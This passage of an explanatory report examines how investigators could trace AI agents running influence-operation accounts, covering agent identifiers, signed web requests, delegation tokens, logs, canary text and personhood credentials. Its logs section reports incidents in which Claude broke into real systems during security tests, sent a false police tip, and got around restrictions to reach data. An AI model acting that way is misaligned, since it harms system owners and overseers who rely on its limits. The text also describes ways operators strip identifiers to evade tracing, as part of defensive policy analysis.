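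A user can also break the family link by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand, and the company will see two unrelated agents. If someone runs their own software on top of two companies' models, neither company will know that the resulting agent exists. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper that Chan co-wrote, adds that people can steal identifiers, and that attackers could use them to pick out particular agents and their users. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues warn against using an identifier as the sole evidence in an investigation, which could lead to false accusations against people who cannot show where the system failed.

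Little infrastructure for tracing agents is in everyday use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an agent's actions to its user, its developer and the company running it. *AICID* (2026) presents a small working registry for AI systems that contribute to research. Each system gets a number, a public profile, the name of its base model and a linked human operator. That record would have answered the main question about MJ Rathbun, but the people running Marta, unlike scientists, have no reason to register their tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds agent infrastructure less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour, which is the part an investigator needs.

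### Signed web requests

Every action an agent takes on a website, such as a post, follow or vote, reaches the site as a request, so a signature on each request would cover them all. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group on this called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current method. Meunier works at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and Major at Google.

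1. The company that runs the agent creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public one in a directory on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software signs certain parts with the private key. It adds the directory's address, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The receiving website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.

At present a site mostly identifies a program by the name it gives itself, which anyone can copy, or by its internet address, which may belong to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers. A signature is much harder to fake, but it proves only that somebody with a key published at a particular web address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised what it did. They also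 advise against giving individuals their own keys, because websites could use them to track people. The signature is therefore designed to lead to a company, and tracing the agent any further depends on that company.

A signature's value as evidence depends heavily on what it covers. The minimum version covers the name of the website but not the action. Anyone who obtains such a request can reuse its signature on the same site for a different action, with different text, until it expires, and the recommended limit is 24 hours. A platform's record of a basic signature beside Marta's post would therefore not prove that the agent sent those words. The agent can also sign a digest, a hash of the text it is sending, so that the signature fits only that text. The method leaves this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, so a platform that wants evidence about posts would have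 to require it.

Stolen keys are another weak point, because there is no way to revoke them. The company can delete a stolen key from its directory, but websites that have saved a copy keep accepting it until they next refresh. An operator can also abandon one web address and set up another, and the two will look unrelated.

The method is still a draft, which expires in March 2027 unless renewed or replaced. Meunier and Major circulated it under their own names until the working group took it over in late summer 2026. Some services already send signatures in an earlier format.

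### Showing that a person delegated the task

Many agents act through a person's login, using that person's password or a saved browser session, so the platform attributes the agent's actions to the person. A delegation credential would record which user authorized which agent, what the agent may do, and when the permission expires.

South and colleagues propose such a credential in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one site with an account from another. The user's identity provider, such as the company that holds that account, vouches for the user. The agent has its own identifier, and a signed token links it to the user and limits what it may do. The paper distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one company's systems, from global ones that any site can look up. An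 investigator following an agent across platforms needs a global identifier, or a company willing to match its local identifier to the agent.

Existing login systems are poorly suited to agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, explains that OAuth 2.0 is designed for a user who is present to give consent and who delegates access once, to one program. Developers who use it unchanged tend either to let the agent reuse the user's token, which makes the agent indistinguishable from the user, or to give it a permanent key with broad permissions.

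Tracing gets harder when agents delegate to other agents. If Marta's agent passes the writing to a second agent, and the second passes the posting to a third, the platform should be able to trace the permission back to Marta. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard lets every site along such a chain do this. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes an extension with fields for delegation chains, but despite its official-sounding name, it is one author's proposal.

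The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, concluded in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that current standards can serve agents inside a single organisation but fall short when agents cross between organisations or delegate to one another. The US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how to apply existing identity standards to software agents. Both efforts mainly address companies that let agents into their own systems. Those companies know their users and can refuse an agent that lacks credentials. Tracing agents is much harder on a social media platform with anonymous accounts, where nobody has a commercial need to know which employee gave an agent its instructions.

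Even a perfect delegation credential would stop at the marketing firm and reveal nothing about the rival party.

### One post, from the request to the operator

If all these parts worked and the firm used a hosted agent that complied with them, the investigator could trace one of Marta's posts as follows.

| Step | What happens | Record it leaves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A member of the firm's staff tells an agent to run Marta's account until election day | Customer account, instructions, delegation token, agent identifier | AI company |
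| 2 | The agent starts a second agent to write posts | New identifier, linked to the first | AI company |
| 3 | The second agent sends a post | Signed request with a digest of the text, the identifier and the token | Platform |
| 4 | The platform checks the signature and publishes the post | Post number stored with the identifier, account and time | Platform |
| 5 | The investigator asks the platform about the post | The AI company's name and the identifier | Investigator, once the platform answers |
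| 6 | A court orders the AI company to look up the identifier | Parent agent, its other agents, customer and payment details | AI company, then the court |

Step 3 would take some additional work. Meunier and Major's signature does not define an agent identifier or a delegation token. It does allow an agent to add information to a request and sign that too, but the platform would have to ask for that information.

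The last step improves on everything in the earlier search for links between accounts, because it would trace all sixty-one accounts to the same parent despite their different wording, posting times and pictures. The investigator could trace a vote or a follow the same way, even with no text to compare. As with any match in provider records, a reseller or a stolen login could still mislead her.

Chan and colleagues describe a similar trace for scam phone calls. A telephone company stores each agent's identifier with its record of the call, victims complain, and the police follow the identifiers to the agent's creator and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might find the creator and user anyway through internet addresses, so identifiers might only save time. Identifiers would probably help more in Marta's case, since an internet address would lead to the AI company's servers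 and not to the firm.

### Logs and incident reports

Companies that run agents already keep enormous records, but finding one bad action in them is difficult, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. After an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found the set in August only because it was gathering files to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

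It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found no further break-ins of similar severity. The false police tip came to light even later.

If the receiving website stores an identifier, this search becomes a lookup. Had the police form recorded one, the department could have sent it to Anthropic, and somebody could have opened the right transcript within the hour. The police would still have needed a reason to look at a message in a spam folder. The signature would be more useful if the form automatically rejected or set aside anything an agent signs.

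For each action, a useful log could record the agent's identifier and its parent's, the time, the website, the type of action, a hash of whatever the agent sent and a reference to the person who gave the instructions. It does not need to hold whole conversations. The platform would keep a matching entry, so neither side could alter its own copy without creating a mismatch. This matters when the AI company is also under suspicion, as in Philadelphia and Canberra. How long to keep the log is a matter of judgement, and Chan and colleagues draw a comparison with the set periods for which financial institutions must keep their records. Three months would have covered both cases, with about a week to spare in Australia.

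An incident is reported only if someone notices it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the police tip along with cases in which Claude ran commands on servers through software flaws or got around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, but withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding such details is reasonable for a security hole, but a report on an influence operation should list the accounts, identifiers and times, because readers could not check anything without them.

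The Australian documents also show how much depends on who receives the report. OpenAI wrote to a general inbox, and the message sat there for most of two days and then a weekend before staff began to validate it. Before the next campaign, companies and election authorities could agree, at little cost, on a named contact who answers at night. Australia's government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027, and the incident has strengthened the case for it.

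### Agents that carry no identifier

Hostile operators will not take part in any of this. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, as CopyCop already does for its articles, and connect it to free agent software. Their agent will have no identifier or signature, and no company will keep records of it. Meunier and Major concede this, since their method is for honest programs that want websites to recognise them.

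The objection holds for the most careful operators but not for all the others. Many operators in the 2026 takedown reports used hosted services and told the chatbot who they were, long after companies had begun publishing such cases. Some would keep doing this even if their agents carried identifiers, especially if the platform stored the identifier without displaying it.

Others would use a hosted agent but remove its identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace these agents that needs no advance registration. The investigating authority plants a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, where the agent will read it, and the company that runs the agent searches its records for that text. In Marta's case, an official could send her a private message that mentions an invented street, then ask the large AI companies which customer's agent received it. In the paper's tests,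 simple canaries worked almost perfectly on agents whose owners were not trying to hide. More elaborate canaries rely on meaning, so they survive paraphrasing, and filtering them out makes the agent worse at its task.

This method works only while the agent is still running, and only with companies that keep records. It finds nothing if the model runs on the firm's own computer. The official may also be deceiving a real nurse, which a platform's rules or a country's law may forbid.

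The usual answer for self-run agents is that platforms can treat accounts without identifiers differently. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how fast these accounts may act, and asking for an identifier when an account fails a test that people normally pass, such as a CAPTCHA. They would not shut unidentified agents out completely.

A missing identifier is stronger evidence that an agent is hostile when more honest agents carry one. Suppose a platform already knows from their behaviour that 1,000 accounts are automated, of which 100 are hostile and never identify themselves. If only 20% of the 900 honest agents identify themselves, 720 do not, and an unidentified agent has about a 12% chance of being hostile. If 95% do, only 45 honest agents lack an identifier, and the chance rises to 69%. Most requests today carry no signature, so Meunier and Major are right that a website can learn nothing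 about the sender from a missing one.

The example also assumes the platform can tell that an account is automated. An agent that controls an ordinary web browser and uses Marta's login at a human pace may look like Marta. Its lack of an agent identifier would then not distinguish it from the millions of people who use the platform, since they don't have one either.

A limit on each account does little against somebody who can open as many accounts as they like. Marta posts twice a day and would never reach a cap of ten. One alternative is to limit accounts by person.

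### Proof that there is a person

A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out the design in *Personhood credentials* (2024). A trusted body, perhaps a government office, checks each person once and issues one credential. When the person joins a site, cryptography proves that they hold a valid credential and gives the site a pseudonym for them. If they try to open a second account there, the site receives the same pseudonym and can refuse. The pseudonym is different on every site, so sites cannot use it to link a person's accounts.

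If a platform required a personhood credential for each account, the marketing firm would need credentials from sixty-one people, which would not be hard to find. At a hypothetical rental price of $20 each, Marta's network would cost $1,220, a small expense for a political campaign. A network of 500,000 accounts, like the gift-card scam that Meta removed, would cost $10 million. Personhood credentials would therefore hurt crude mass operations far more than small, patient ones.

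A proof-of-personhood credential shows only that a person stood behind the account at sign-up, and that person may have handed the account to an agent a minute later. Chan and colleagues list proof of personhood among the systems that resemble agent identifiers but do a different job, since it picks out a unique human and provides no information about any AI system. A government that issues credentials could also issue extra ones to its own propagandists, and a platform abroad would have no easy way to tell.

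Some credentials already exist. World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, issues one after scanning a person's irises. People don't need a passport to get one, but they have to trust a private company with a scan of their eyes.

Limiting unidentified accounts would harm several groups that have nothing to do with influence operations, including anonymous users. A pseudonym protects a real nurse, for example, only while its issuer keeps no list linking it to her. An agent identifier can work like an advertising cookie, letting sites that share data track what the agent's user does. Governments could also use such records to find critics, as they could with any mark that traces a user.

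Tracing agents would also burden people who write or run free software. An enthusiast who runs a harmless agent at home has no AI company to vouch for it. Chan and colleagues fear that such users could lose access to services or have to move to a commercial provider. They suggest a free service that issues identifiers automatically, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website security certificates this way. But such a service would also issue identifiers to Marta's operators, and an identifier would prove only that the same agent had come back, not who owned it.

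Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank estimates, and refugees and people with irregular immigration status may have good reasons not to seek it. If a platform showed unverified accounts to fewer people, these users would lose reach first. They include the migrants whom operators like to impersonate, so a rule meant to protect real voices could silence some of them.

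A narrower rule does less damage. Platforms could leave ordinary posting alone and ask for an agent identifier or a personhood credential only for actions whose effect depends on volume or money, such as political advertisements, poll votes and thousands of follows in a day. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend identifiers mainly for large payments and for contacting people, and advise against requiring them everywhere. Marta could still post her picture, but her agent would find it harder to buy the advertisement and fill the newspaper's poll.

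### Proposals against swarms of agents

Most of these ideas concern one agent at a time. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) is about large groups of agents that coordinate towards a goal. These agents keep lasting identities and memories, vary what they write and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. The article recommends combining several defences, on the assumption that each will sometimes fail.

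One defence is to search continuously for coordination that is statistically unlikely among independent people, with audits so that outsiders can check the results. It needs no help from the operator, so it is the best defence against agents without identifiers, but it has also had the most discouraging test results so far. Against the most careful campaigns in the Telegram experiments, most of the channels it flagged were genuine, so a platform should use such a detector only to choose which accounts to examine.

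Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to simulate swarms, so that platforms find the weaknesses in their defences before real swarms do. A platform should tell its simulated swarm to avoid detection and give it the detector's results to practise against, which the University of Southern California researchers did not do.

The article supports ways for people to prove they are human without giving up their privacy, though these face the difficulties already described. It also favors making fake engagement unprofitable, for instance by having platforms and advertisers discount it when they count views. That could deter commercial operators, such as an agency whose client pays per thousand views, but a government that wants to change an election result will pay regardless.

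The last proposal is an AI Influence Observatory, a network of researchers and other groups that would pool evidence about such campaigns. It could fill a gap, because no single company sees a whole operation. If platforms shared the identifiers attached to signed posts, the observatory could notice that accounts on four platforms belonged to agents created by the same parent agent. The same records would be valuable to a government trying to find out which of its critics use AI. If the observatory stored only a keyed hash of each identifier and someone else held the key, it could still spot the overlap but would have no readable list to hand over.
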